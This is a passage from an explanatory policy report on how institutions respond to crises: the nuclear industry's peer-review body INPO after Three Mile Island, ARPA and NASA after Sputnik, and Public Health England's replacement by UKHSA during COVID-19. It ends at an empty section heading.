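In an October 1979 report, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, criticized the operators' training and the utility's management. It also thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the Kemeny Commission concluded that meeting the NRC's rules was not enough and that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

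Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential oil spill commission's 2011 report, dates its founding to December 1979. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the utilities incorporated it before the Kemeny Commission reported. On either date, they created it within a year of the accident and without an act of Congress.

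### How INPO works

Every company licensed to run a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026, reports a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and a staff of about 375, some on loan from utilities. Its board consists of its own head and the chief executives of member companies, so it is controlled largely by executives whose companies it evaluates.

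INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. As the oil spill commission described it in 2011, a team of about 20 spends two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more weeks writing its report. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one visit. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, training and management. INPO discourages checklists, because a plant can satisfy every item on one and still be badly run. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with lighter visits, so each plant has one or the other about every two years.

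The team gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The public never sees the score, but other chief executives do. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes closed meetings at which INPO's president went through the utilities' scores by name in front of their leaders, which made a critical report harder for a chief executive to dismiss.

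A bad score also raises a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers plant damage and the cost of buying replacement power. It receives INPO's evaluation reports and considers the results when it sets premiums.

INPO also evaluates training programs, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. The board renews accreditation every six years and can put a program on probation or withdraw its approval. The NRC accepts accreditation as meeting its training rule.

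To avoid missing another warning like the one from Davis-Besse, members must report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, the most urgent within six working days. INPO analyzes the reports and sends out the lessons, ranked by four levels of importance. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and evaluation teams check that they have.

If a utility ignores all this, INPO's head can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend its membership, but INPO cannot close a plant.

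### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested these powers. In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant was getting worse. INPO rated it 5 a year later and 4 in October 1986. The company promised improvements each time.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had not discovered this. General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, reported the sleeping to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act. People the company later interviewed described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

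The company blamed the operators, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, blamed their superiors. In August 1987 he told a committee of the company's board that its recovery plan would not last. In September the NRC also refused to accept that the problems were confined to the plant, and INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. On January 11, 1988, Pate sent the committee a 12-page letter that listed years of ignored warnings and called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

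John Austin, the company's president, forwarded INPO's letter to the NRC on January 29 and wrote in his cover note that it raised no new issues of substance (Austin, 1988). Four days later the company announced his early retirement, which an NRC status report described as a response to the letter. In March the company named a new president and said that its chairman, James Everett, would also retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

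INPO therefore helped remove managers whom the NRC's order had left in place for ten months. But it had known about the plant's decline for more than two years before the shutdown and had been unable to stop it. Pate's letter also arrived when the company badly needed the NRC's permission to restart. The first reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the second until that December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the cost of the shutdown to the company at about $250 million.

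### Why utilities accepted INPO's judgment

Rees attributes INPO's influence to the utilities' dependence on one another. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant. A careless utility therefore threatened the competent ones, which gave them good reason to pressure it. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, cites the cancellation of 100 new plants after the accident, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed.

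The Price-Anderson Act reinforced this dependence. It requires all reactor owners to contribute if damage from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" that made the plants one another's insurers.

A shared fate does not by itself make companies behave well, because each can save money and hope that the others will be careful. Rees therefore also stresses the NRC's role. A utility that defied INPO risked harsher treatment by a regulator that could shut it down, as happened at Peach Bottom. Investment banks also shared a reputation, but in 2004 their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), let the largest ones assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the oil spill commission.

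### The performance record

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. The capacity factor in the table is the electricity reactors produced as a share of what they would have produced at full power all year. Collective dose is the total radiation exposure of all workers at a reactor, averaged across reactors.

| | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 65% | 56% | 66% | 88% |
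| Collective dose per reactor (person-rem) | about 500 | about 790 | about 330 | about 120 |

In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, known as scrams. By the 2000s most reactors had none in a given year. Events that the NRC classed as significant fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997.

Industry accounts often measure progress from 1980, which makes INPO look better than measuring from 1978 would. After the accident, many reactors stood idle while workers made changes the NRC required, and this work exposed the workers to more radiation. By 1990, when INPO was ten years old, the capacity factor had barely risen above its 1978 level. Worker dose and scrams improved earlier, and INPO's visiting teams could influence them more directly.

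The improvement has mostly held. At the end of 2024 the industry's median capability factor, a similar measure, was above 93 percent. But scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO also admits the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious equipment failures and errors from their 2021 level.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Because every American nuclear utility joined INPO, no group of non-members exists for comparison. Several other changes could have produced the same trends.

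After the accident, the NRC issued its own rules requiring better control rooms, more training and stronger emergency plans, and it stationed inspectors at the plants. These rules probably explain much of the improvement in safety, though the NRC was slow to enforce some of them. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, including some that the NRC had treated as resolved since 1978.

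The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that reactors also tend to have more trouble when they are new. Three Mile Island's second reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months before its accident. About 40 reactors opened in the 1980s, which would have held back the average capacity factor in that decade and raised it in the next as their operators gained experience. This explanation fits the trend better than INPO's history does. Experience did not guarantee good management, however, since Peach Bottom had been running for more than a decade when its operators fell asleep.

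The closure of weak plants explains less of the gain. Nine of the 112 reactors operating in 1990 closed by 1998. Assuming all reactors were the same size, the other 103 would have averaged about 72 percent of capacity in 1990 even if those nine had produced nothing. Closures could therefore account for at most 6 of the 22 percentage points gained by 2000.

Profit seems to have mattered too. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with those at unsold reactors over the same period. Safety improved after the sales and the reactors produced more electricity, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Despite previous worries, evidence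 suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), a summary of the research, explains that an owner in a competitive market has an interest in avoiding safety incidents. An independent owner lost revenue during a shutdown, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers.

INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors, so neither can easily explain the difference between the groups. For the same reason, Hausman's study cannot show how much INPO improved reactors as a whole. The comparison would also be misleading if buyers chose the plants that were easiest to improve.

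Evidence about particular problems is more favorable to INPO but not conclusive. For example, main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO began sending specialists to review them in 2004. It stopped the reviews once the record improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 after new problems. Since INPO steps in after bad years, some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway through regression to the mean.

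Jeff Place, an executive vice president at INPO, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that utility staff deserved most of the credit. INPO probably made a real contribution too, though its size is unknown, especially through training and shared reports of mistakes, which no single utility could have organized alone.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

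In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the water at that spot. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, as it had at Three Mile Island.

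The owner of Davis-Besse had put off cleaning and inspecting the reactor's lid for years, although the industry knew that boric acid corroded steel. INPO's regular evaluations did not prevent this. The NRC also failed. It had wanted plants of this type inspected by the end of 2001 but let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The plant stayed shut for two years.

INPO responded in 2003 with specialist visits to look for such leaks, and in 2004 with principles for a strong safety culture. Both were sensible, but they came more than two decades after INPO's founding, and only after trouble at the plant whose 1977 near miss had become the standard argument for sharing lessons. Visiting peers are good at spotting practices that are worse than their own, but they are less likely to question a risk that the whole industry has learned to tolerate.

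### Secrecy and the regulator

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. It argues that employees would be less frank with visiting teams if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1990 a federal court ruled that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports secret, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 1992. The drawback is that people who live near a plant cannot find out whether others in the industry consider it one of the worst in the country.

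Secrecy also reduced what the NRC published. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, and it recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. GAO found no sign that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

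That temptation has returned. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees is right, that culture depends partly on fear of the NRC, so cutting inspections because INPO works well could make INPO less effective.

### Copies of the model

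Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and INPO runs its Atlanta center. The owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant belonged to the association when a tsunami overwhelmed the plant in 2011. Neither peer review nor Japan's regulator had made the company build adequate defenses.

The chemical industry launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Its members promised to follow safety and environmental codes. The American trade association can expel members that break this promise, though the oil spill commission thought pressure from other executives mattered more. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members were improving their environmental record no faster than other chemical companies. At the time, the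 program had no outside inspections and little punishment for companies that ignored the codes.

After Deepwater Horizon, INPO officials explained their model to the oil spill commission. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said that any similar body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). In 2011 the oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, which promotes independent audits and shares lessons from accidents. But the Center belongs to the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, whereas INPO stays out of politics to protect its credibility. Oil companies also compete with one another, while most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew.

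Some companies now entering the American reactor market are less convinced that they need INPO. Of nine companies in a federal program for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Some hesitation is reasonable, because INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors. But a startup with no working reactor has less to lose from an accident than the established utilities do, and the utilities cannot make it join.

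## ARPA and NASA after Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed no one, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, so the launch served as a warning. Within a year, the US government had opened the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which took over military space projects, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which ran civilian spaceflight. Their job was to build things, whereas a drilling regulator or an audit board has to control what companies do.

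In a chapter on ARPA's origins, Van Atta describes Sputnik as a modest technical achievement with a massive psychological and political effect. Both superpowers were known to be working on satellites for an international research program, but many Americans never imagined that the Soviet Union would be first, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik Surprise*. (ARPA became DARPA in 1972.) Intelligence analysts, however, had told President Dwight Eisenhower in November 1956 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite within about a year.

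### The president, Congress and the armed services

Eisenhower said that Sputnik had not changed the country's security at all, and he worried that frightened politicians would overspend on weapons. According to NASA's history of its origins, he also wanted to establish "freedom of space" in international law, the principle that satellites may pass over other countries. Sputnik set a useful precedent by passing over the United States.

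Congress wanted strong action at once, while President Eisenhower preferred to move more deliberately, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions. The Army and the Air Force each claimed space for itself, and the Navy proposed a joint organization because it had no chance of winning the whole task. Each service expected that whichever one developed the first space weapons would operate them. Eisenhower, a former general, was tired of paying for the services' competing missiles.

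As in later crises, reformers already had proposals. In 1954 a House subcommittee had recommended that the Secretary of Defense's office fund basic research directly. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had told senators in 1956 that new weapons no longer fit the old division of work among the services. Eisenhower made Killian his science adviser in November 1957. NASA's *Major Events Leading to Project Mercury* records that in January 1958 two groups of rocket specialists called for a space agency independent of the Department of Defense.

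### ARPA's two years in space

Neil McElroy, a former soap company executive, became Secretary of Defense five days after Sputnik. On November 20 he told Congress he would put satellites and missile defense under a single new agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally objected. In December the Air Force tried to set up its own space directorate while McElroy was in Europe, and he forced it to back down. Eisenhower's support settled the dispute, and the new agency, ARPA, opened on February 7, 1958.

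ARPA's first director, Roy Johnson of General Electric, had no professional staff when he arrived. The agency borrowed scientists from industry through a nonprofit institute, which could pay more than the government, and had about 25 of them by mid-1958. Its headquarters had about 70 professionals by June 1959. ARPA's budget for the fiscal year that began in July 1958 was $520 million, the largest of its first 17 years, although the original request for $500 million had been little more than a guess.

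ARPA's small staff could manage its large budget because the agency chose the projects and left most of the contracting to the military services. The services' purchasing offices already had the lawyers and accountants that the Transportation Security Administration later lacked. ARPA also declined to take over the Army's rocket center in Alabama because running it would have taken too much of the managers' time.

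Congress gave ARPA authority over the president's space projects for only one year. Senator Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, called the agency "a temporary expediency" that kept work moving while Congress decided who should control space. A temporary agency was a good way to handle a short policy window because it let the government act quickly without settling the permanent design. But the one-year limit also made ARPA harder to run, since its leaders could not promise recruits that it would remain the space agency.

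ARPA soon lost most of its space work. The civilian projects began moving to NASA in late 1958, and in September 1959 McElroy assigned the main military satellite systems to the services. Roy Johnson, who had fought for a military program to put people in space, left disillusioned that autumn. By fiscal year 1961 ARPA's budget had fallen to about $200 million.

ARPA still made some useful decisions in those two years. It stopped the services from each developing its own set of rockets, and it backed an untested hydrogen-fueled upper stage, Centaur, that became a mainstay of American spaceflight. It also rescued an Army project for a reconnaissance satellite by turning it into a weather satellite, TIROS. Engineers had to make the cameras less sharp to assure the Air Force that the Army was not still building a spy satellite. The simpler cameras turned out to be lighter and more reliable. NASA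 launched TIROS in April 1960, and it sent back about 23,000 pictures in under three months.

After losing its space projects, ARPA concentrated on missile defense, nuclear test detection and new materials, and it added computing in the early 1960s. Its new role was longer-range research that no single military service would fund. Because ARPA survived by changing its role, its later reputation is weak evidence of how well the original design worked.

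### How NASA grew

Eisenhower sent Congress a bill for a civilian space agency on April 2, 1958. The Defense Department worried that the draft would let civilians veto military projects, and Congress changed the wording to leave weapons and military operations with the department. Eisenhower signed the act on July 29, and NASA opened on October 1, almost a year after Sputnik.

NASA began as an enlarged version of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a 43-year-old agency that researched aircraft. It then added other groups one at a time.

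| Date | What NASA took over |
|---|---|
| October 1, 1958 | NACA, with four laboratories and some 8,000 employees |
| November 1958 | The Navy's Vanguard satellite project, with 150 researchers, and ARPA's Pioneer Moon probes |
| December 3, 1958 | The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, from the Army |
| April 1959 | The TIROS weather satellite, from ARPA |
| July 1, 1960 | Wernher von Braun's rocket team and its Saturn rocket, from the Army |

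The Army objected in the press to losing its groups to NASA, and Eisenhower had to order the transfer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory himself. Von Braun's team stayed with the Army for almost two more years, though it agreed to work for NASA in the meantime. Many of the Vanguard staff stayed in their old offices until a new center opened in Maryland in 1960. Unlike the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed most of its 22 agencies at once, NASA could handle its transfers one at a time. The groups it absorbed also did related work.

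### Failed launches and a late Project Mercury

Rockets failed often in these years, no matter who was in charge. The table covers four early American programs, some of which began before ARPA or NASA existed.

| Program | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard satellites | December 1957 to September 1959 | 11 | 3 |
| Explorer satellites on Army rockets | January to August 1958 | 5 | 3 |
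| Pioneer Moon probes | August 1958 to March 1959 | 5 | 1 |
| Discoverer flights, counting a returned capsule as success | February 1959 to August 1960 | 14 | 2 |

Even the one successful Pioneer probe passed the Moon at a distance of about 37,000 miles. In September 1959 a Soviet probe hit the Moon, and in October another photographed its far side. American failures were more embarrassing because they were public, while the Soviet Union had hidden the loss of three Moon probes in 1958. Still, NASA's first six Ranger probes also failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures of the Moon in 1964.

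NASA organized its program to put a person in space, later named Project Mercury, six days after the agency opened. It first planned to have an astronaut in orbit in 1960. In July of that year, an Atlas rocket carrying an empty Mercury capsule broke up about a minute after launch. In November, a smaller Redstone rocket rose four inches and settled back on its pad. Another Redstone took a chimpanzee higher and faster than planned in January 1961, and von Braun's team insisted on one more test before risking an astronaut.

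NASA flew the extra test in March, and on April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Alan Shepard made a 15-minute flight on May 5 without reaching orbit. John Glenn orbited the Earth on February 20, 1962, more than a year behind the original schedule. Mercury cost about $400 million and ended in 1963 after six flights with astronauts, all of whom came home safely. NASA lost the race to put a person in orbit, but it had not let the competition affect its judgment of when a rocket was safe.

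### Capacity, goals and money

The teams and technology that the agencies inherited best explain the earliest successes. Von Braun's team and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958, a week before ARPA opened. They did it less than three months after getting permission, because the Army had been working on the rocket for years. In 1955, the government had chosen Vanguard over their proposal.

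Vanguard also shows the limits of this explanation, since eight of its 11 launches failed even though its team was experienced too. A new agency that takes over a team of experts also takes over the gaps in their knowledge. And if the experts mattered most, they might have succeeded under another organization. Michael Neufeld, a space historian at the Smithsonian, told Defense Media Network that in 1958 the Air Force could well have ended up dominating the country's space program. Such a program might have reached orbit just as soon, though it would probably have done less civilian science.

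A clear, visible goal also helped, because engineers knew immediately when a satellite had failed to reach orbit and could usually find out why. But a visible goal can also lead an agency to pursue the wrong thing. In December 1958 ARPA put an entire Atlas rocket into orbit so that the United States could announce a satellite of almost 9,000 pounds. The useful payload weighed about 100 pounds, and ARPA's chief scientist, Herbert York, thought the project hollow. The most famous goal, landing a person on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, dates only from May 1961, so it cannot explain earlier results. ARPA also did some of its best work after 1960, when it no longer had one overriding goal.

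Money was scarcer at first than people tend to remember. Killian and the president's budget office tried to hold first-year space spending for both agencies to $300 million, excluding reconnaissance satellites. NASA received about $331 million for fiscal year 1959 and $964 million for 1961. Its budget passed $5 billion only in the mid-1960s, when it had more than 30,000 employees. Money therefore explains the Moon landing much better than it explains the agencies' performance in their first two years. It also seems a poor explanation for ARPA's most admired research, which came after the agency's budget had fallen by more than half.

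Later copies of ARPA also suggest that its small staff and freedom to take risks were not enough by themselves. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created one, HSARPA, which had little control over its budget and never gained comparable influence. The Department of Energy's version, ARPA-E, received its first money in 2009 and has funded hundreds of projects. But it has no customer like the armed services, which can buy what ARPA invents, so its inventions need private investors to reach the market.

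### Building and regulating

NASA and ARPA asked companies for things they wanted to sell. When ARPA sought unusual ideas about missile defense in early 1959, it invited 48 organizations to a conference; 42 came, and 30 submitted proposals. A company bidding for a contract is eager to show what it can do. Banks, audit firms and oil companies have no such reason to welcome an inspector, and regulators also need to find out what companies would rather hide.

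An agency that builds things can also tolerate more failures than a safety regulator, which may learn that its rules were inadequate only when people die. The Discoverer program repeatedly lost capsules before recovering one, and its engineers learned something from each loss.

Even the staffing methods that suited ARPA would be riskier for a regulator. Nearly all of ARPA's borrowed scientists came from industry, many from defense contractors such as Lockheed, and they had a large say in which companies won contracts. Critics objected, and in the winter of 1958–59 ARPA hired more government specialists and set up a council to review the scientists' advice. A failed test would often reveal a bad choice of contractor, but if a regulator borrowed its experts from the companies it oversaw, the resulting regulatory capture could stay hidden for years.

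The work of builders and regulators overlaps. Like regulators, ARPA met fierce resistance, in its case from the armed services, and it prevailed only because the president took its side. Builders can also supply tools that regulators need. ARPA's research on detecting nuclear explosions informed the negotiations that led to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But better sensors did not resolve the political disagreements, and the negotiators failed to agree on a ban that covered underground tests.

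### What people remember

ARPA is known largely for successes such as ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet, but missile defense took 40 to 50 percent of its budget for much of the 1960s. ARPA also paid for early work on a spacecraft that would have reached orbit by setting off about 500 small nuclear bombs behind it. Its Project AGILE supported American efforts in Vietnam for a decade, and *DARPA*, an anniversary publication about the agency, calls much of that work naive and poorly managed.

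A defender of ARPA could fairly reply that a research agency should have many failures, because one invention as valuable as ARPANET can outweigh all of them. That reasoning does not apply to a safety regulator, because a hundred good inspections do not make up for missing the fault that destroys an oil rig.

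## The replacement of Public Health England during the COVID-19 pandemic

The British government replaced Public Health England (PHE) during the emergency that had damaged PHE's reputation, whereas the US government founded ARPA and NASA after a shock that had harmed no one. Ministers announced the decision to replace PHE in August 2020, five months after the first COVID-19 lockdown began. Its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), took over fully in October 2021.

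### What PHE did and what it did not control

The government created PHE in 2013 from the Health Protection Agency and more than 70 other bodies, according to the Institute for Government study *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023). PHE had two main jobs. Its health protection staff dealt with infectious diseases and other outside threats. Its health improvement staff designed screening programs and tried to reduce obesity and smoking. Health improvement took most of the budget before the pandemic.

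Critics blamed PHE mainly for expanding COVID-19 testing too slowly. Nickson's *Getting rid of Public Health England will not make dealing with the coronavirus pandemic easier* explains that the shortage of tests contributed to the decision in March 2020 to stop tracing infected people's contacts. PHE had chosen to rely on its own laboratories and those of the National Health Service (NHS), an approach one of its officials called "more efficient". South Korea used a more decentralized system and expanded testing faster.

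But PHE was an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, so ministers could have ordered it to use other laboratories. It was also never clear whether PHE or the department decided testing strategy. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, reportedly considered emergency legislation to take control of PHE before he learned in June 2020 that the agency already reported to ministers.

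The official COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had no system for testing and tracing that it could expand quickly. PHE shared responsibility for that planning with several governments and many other bodies. In November 2025 the Inquiry described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late".

Ministers had given mass testing to another organization before they abolished PHE. NHS Test and Trace, which was part of the health department despite its name, began work in May 2020, and its budget grew to £37 billion over two years. In April 2021 it still employed more than 2,200 consultants. That October, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that the program had not achieved its main aim of helping to break chains of infection.

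### The transition

PHE's staff learned of its abolition from a Sunday newspaper, while many of them were working on the pandemic. Health Secretary Matt Hancock confirmed it on August 18, 2020. He planned to merge PHE's health protection work with NHS Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new unit that analyzed data on outbreaks. One leadership team took charge of all three immediately, and the merged agency was due to open formally in spring 2021, according to Iacobucci in *Public Health England is axed in favour of new health protection agency*.

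Ministers could close PHE quickly, without a new law, because no statute had established it. But they had given little thought to health improvement. In his speech, Hancock covered it in a few sentences and promised to "consult" on its future.

The government formally established UKHSA in April 2021, but dividing PHE's work proved harder than expected, and PHE did not close until October 1. Its work went to three places:

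| Work | Before | From October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against infectious diseases and other threats | PHE | UKHSA |
| COVID-19 testing and contact tracing | NHS Test and Trace | UKHSA |
| Analysis of outbreak data | Joint Biosecurity Centre | UKHSA |
| Screening programs | PHE | NHS England |
| Obesity, smoking and other health promotion | PHE | Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, in the health department |

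One person involved told Dalton and colleagues that PHE's senior managers spent about 20 percent of their working hours on the abolition in late 2020 and early 2021, during some of the worst months of the pandemic. That figure is one person's recollection, but the work clearly took up managers' time when the government needed them elsewhere. The new health promotion office did not have its computer systems in order until a year after the transfer, and the successor bodies had to compete for a small pool of public health specialists.

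The transition team recorded who was responsible for each function on each date. Within two weeks of UKHSA's full opening, officials discovered that the Immensa laboratory had been reporting incorrect COVID-19 results, and the record made it easier to establish who was accountable.

The Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021, eight weeks after UKHSA fully opened. The agency kept testing running at record levels, although home tests ran short in December. Its scientific and testing work could therefore continue while its administration was in disorder.

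UKHSA then had to shrink before it was fully set up. The government announced its "Living with COVID-19" plan in February 2022 and ended free mass testing in England that April. It had allotted £15 billion to NHS Test and Trace for 2021–22. By 2024–25 the whole of UKHSA cost just under £2 billion, including £427 million for staff, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025). Temporary staff suited a program that would soon end, but relying on them made it harder to build a permanent agency.

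### Accounts the auditor could not judge

Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, issued a disclaimer on UKHSA's first accounts, for 2021–22, meaning that he refused to give an opinion because he lacked the evidence to judge them. A disclaimer is more serious than a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for specified problems. The previous such disclaimer was in 2006, according to Civil Service World's *UKHSA condemned by MPs for staggering financial failings*.

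The National Audit Office's *DHSC annual report and accounts 2021-22* lists three large sums that UKHSA could not support with evidence:

- £794 million of stock that came from the health department
- £1.5 billion of accruals from NHS Test and Trace, which are amounts set down for goods and services received but not yet paid for
- £254 million of stockpiled goods from PHE

For its first six months of full operation, UKHSA had no board or audit committee. It did not properly check its books against its bank statements. It was introducing a new accounting system and relied heavily on temporary staff, even in senior posts, so it often could not find the evidence auditors asked for.

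The Public Accounts Committee's *UK Health Security Agency set up with no formal governance* gives a larger figure of £3.3 billion for Test and Trace stock that nobody could properly account for. That figure probably includes tests and equipment that the agency had already used.

Missing evidence does not mean that the money was stolen or wasted. Some of the problems also predated UKHSA: the health department had kept poor stock records since early in the pandemic. The department received no clean audit opinion between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Department of Health & Social Care accounts 2024-25*. If NHS Test and Trace had stayed there, auditors would probably still have struggled to verify its stock. The reorganization is more clearly to blame for the missing board and the weak bank checks, since ministers had more than a year after the announcement to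 arrange a board and adequate checks.

UKHSA's accounts have improved since then:

| Accounts | Audit opinion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Disclaimed | Missing evidence and weak controls |
| 2022–23 | Disclaimed | Effects of the first disclaimer, and unverified balances at the Covid Vaccine Unit |
| 2023–24 | Qualified | Missing evidence about the Covid Vaccine Unit |
| 2024–25 | Qualified | Vaccine unit figures for the previous year only |

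UKHSA had made some progress that the second disclaimer did not reflect. It could now produce lists of its transactions, but that year it had also taken over the Covid Vaccine Unit from the health department, before its own finances were in order. The Public Accounts Committee's May 2024 report, *UK Health Security Agency's financial controls remain unacceptably weak*, criticized the agency and the department for getting the basics wrong again.

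In December 2025 Davies called the latest result "a significant achievement" and thought a clean opinion for 2025–26 was within reach. He also warned that managers still had to correct too many staff errors. The Department of Homeland Security took ten years to get its first clean opinion, so UKHSA has recovered fairly quickly for a merged agency.

### Outbreaks and preparedness

UKHSA responded to about 15,000 outbreaks and other health threats in 2024–25, but this count doesn't measure how much illness it prevented.

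Disease figures are hard to attribute to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). England had 2,911 confirmed measles cases in 2024, the most since 2012, because vaccination rates had been falling for a decade. That decline began under PHE, and UKHSA depends on the NHS to give the vaccines. In August 2026, UKHSA reported a 50 percent drop in newborn intensive care admissions in the first full year of a program that vaccinates pregnant women against RSV, a virus that can cause severe lung infections in babies. But the vaccine was new, so PHE might have achieved much the same.

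The evidence on preparedness for another pandemic is mixed. UKHSA has bought five million doses of a vaccine against H5 bird flu, enough to give about 7 percent of the population one dose each. It has also expanded genetic monitoring of viruses and helped to run Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise. But in 2023 the Public Accounts Committee found no clear plan for a national emergency stockpile, and it repeated its warnings about preparedness in 2024. PHE had expected the replacement for the country's aging high-security laboratories to open in 2021, but it will not be ready before the mid-2030s.

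### The case for replacing PHE

Hancock wanted an agency with a single mission, to protect people from external threats. PHE's leaders had to divide their attention between epidemics and long-term problems such as obesity. Critics on the right thought the long-term problems had distracted PHE from epidemics, which would be a case of mission displacement. City AM's *Public Health England dropped the ball on the pandemic* makes this argument.

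The merger also addressed a weakness by making one agency responsible for testing. NHS Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre were set up in the emergency, and closing them after the pandemic without a successor could have lost much of what their staff had learned. Health promotion could also benefit from moving into the department, where officials can influence ministers more directly. Dalton and colleagues consider this a legitimate choice, though it moved the work further from local government.

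Nickson replies that ministers could have clarified who was responsible for testing without abolishing PHE. The new agency had the same legal status as PHE and was just as centralized. Several people told Dalton and colleagues that a main motive for the closure was to remove PHE's chief executive, Duncan Selbie. Ministers could have replaced him without closing the agency.

Some also objected to the timing. *Public health by organizational fix* (2023) quotes Richard Murray, head of the health think tank the King's Fund. He accepted that England's response raised questions but said the middle of a pandemic was the wrong time to dismantle the country's public health agency.

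The change also did not settle how independent public health advice should be. King's College London's *Public health reforms in England risk creating a system unfit for purpose* describes interviews with health and policy officials. The researchers concluded that the new bodies' responsibilities were unclear and that ministers might have too much control over them. UKHSA is still an executive agency, and it signed a new framework agreement with the health department in July 2026. PHE's screening work, which went to NHS England, faces another move because the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish that body too.

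Britain had a specialist health protection agency, the Health Protection Agency, until a 2013 reorganization folded it into PHE. The strongest argument for Hancock's merger, which largely recreated that agency, is that Britain lacked one when COVID-19 arrived.

### What British reorganizations cost

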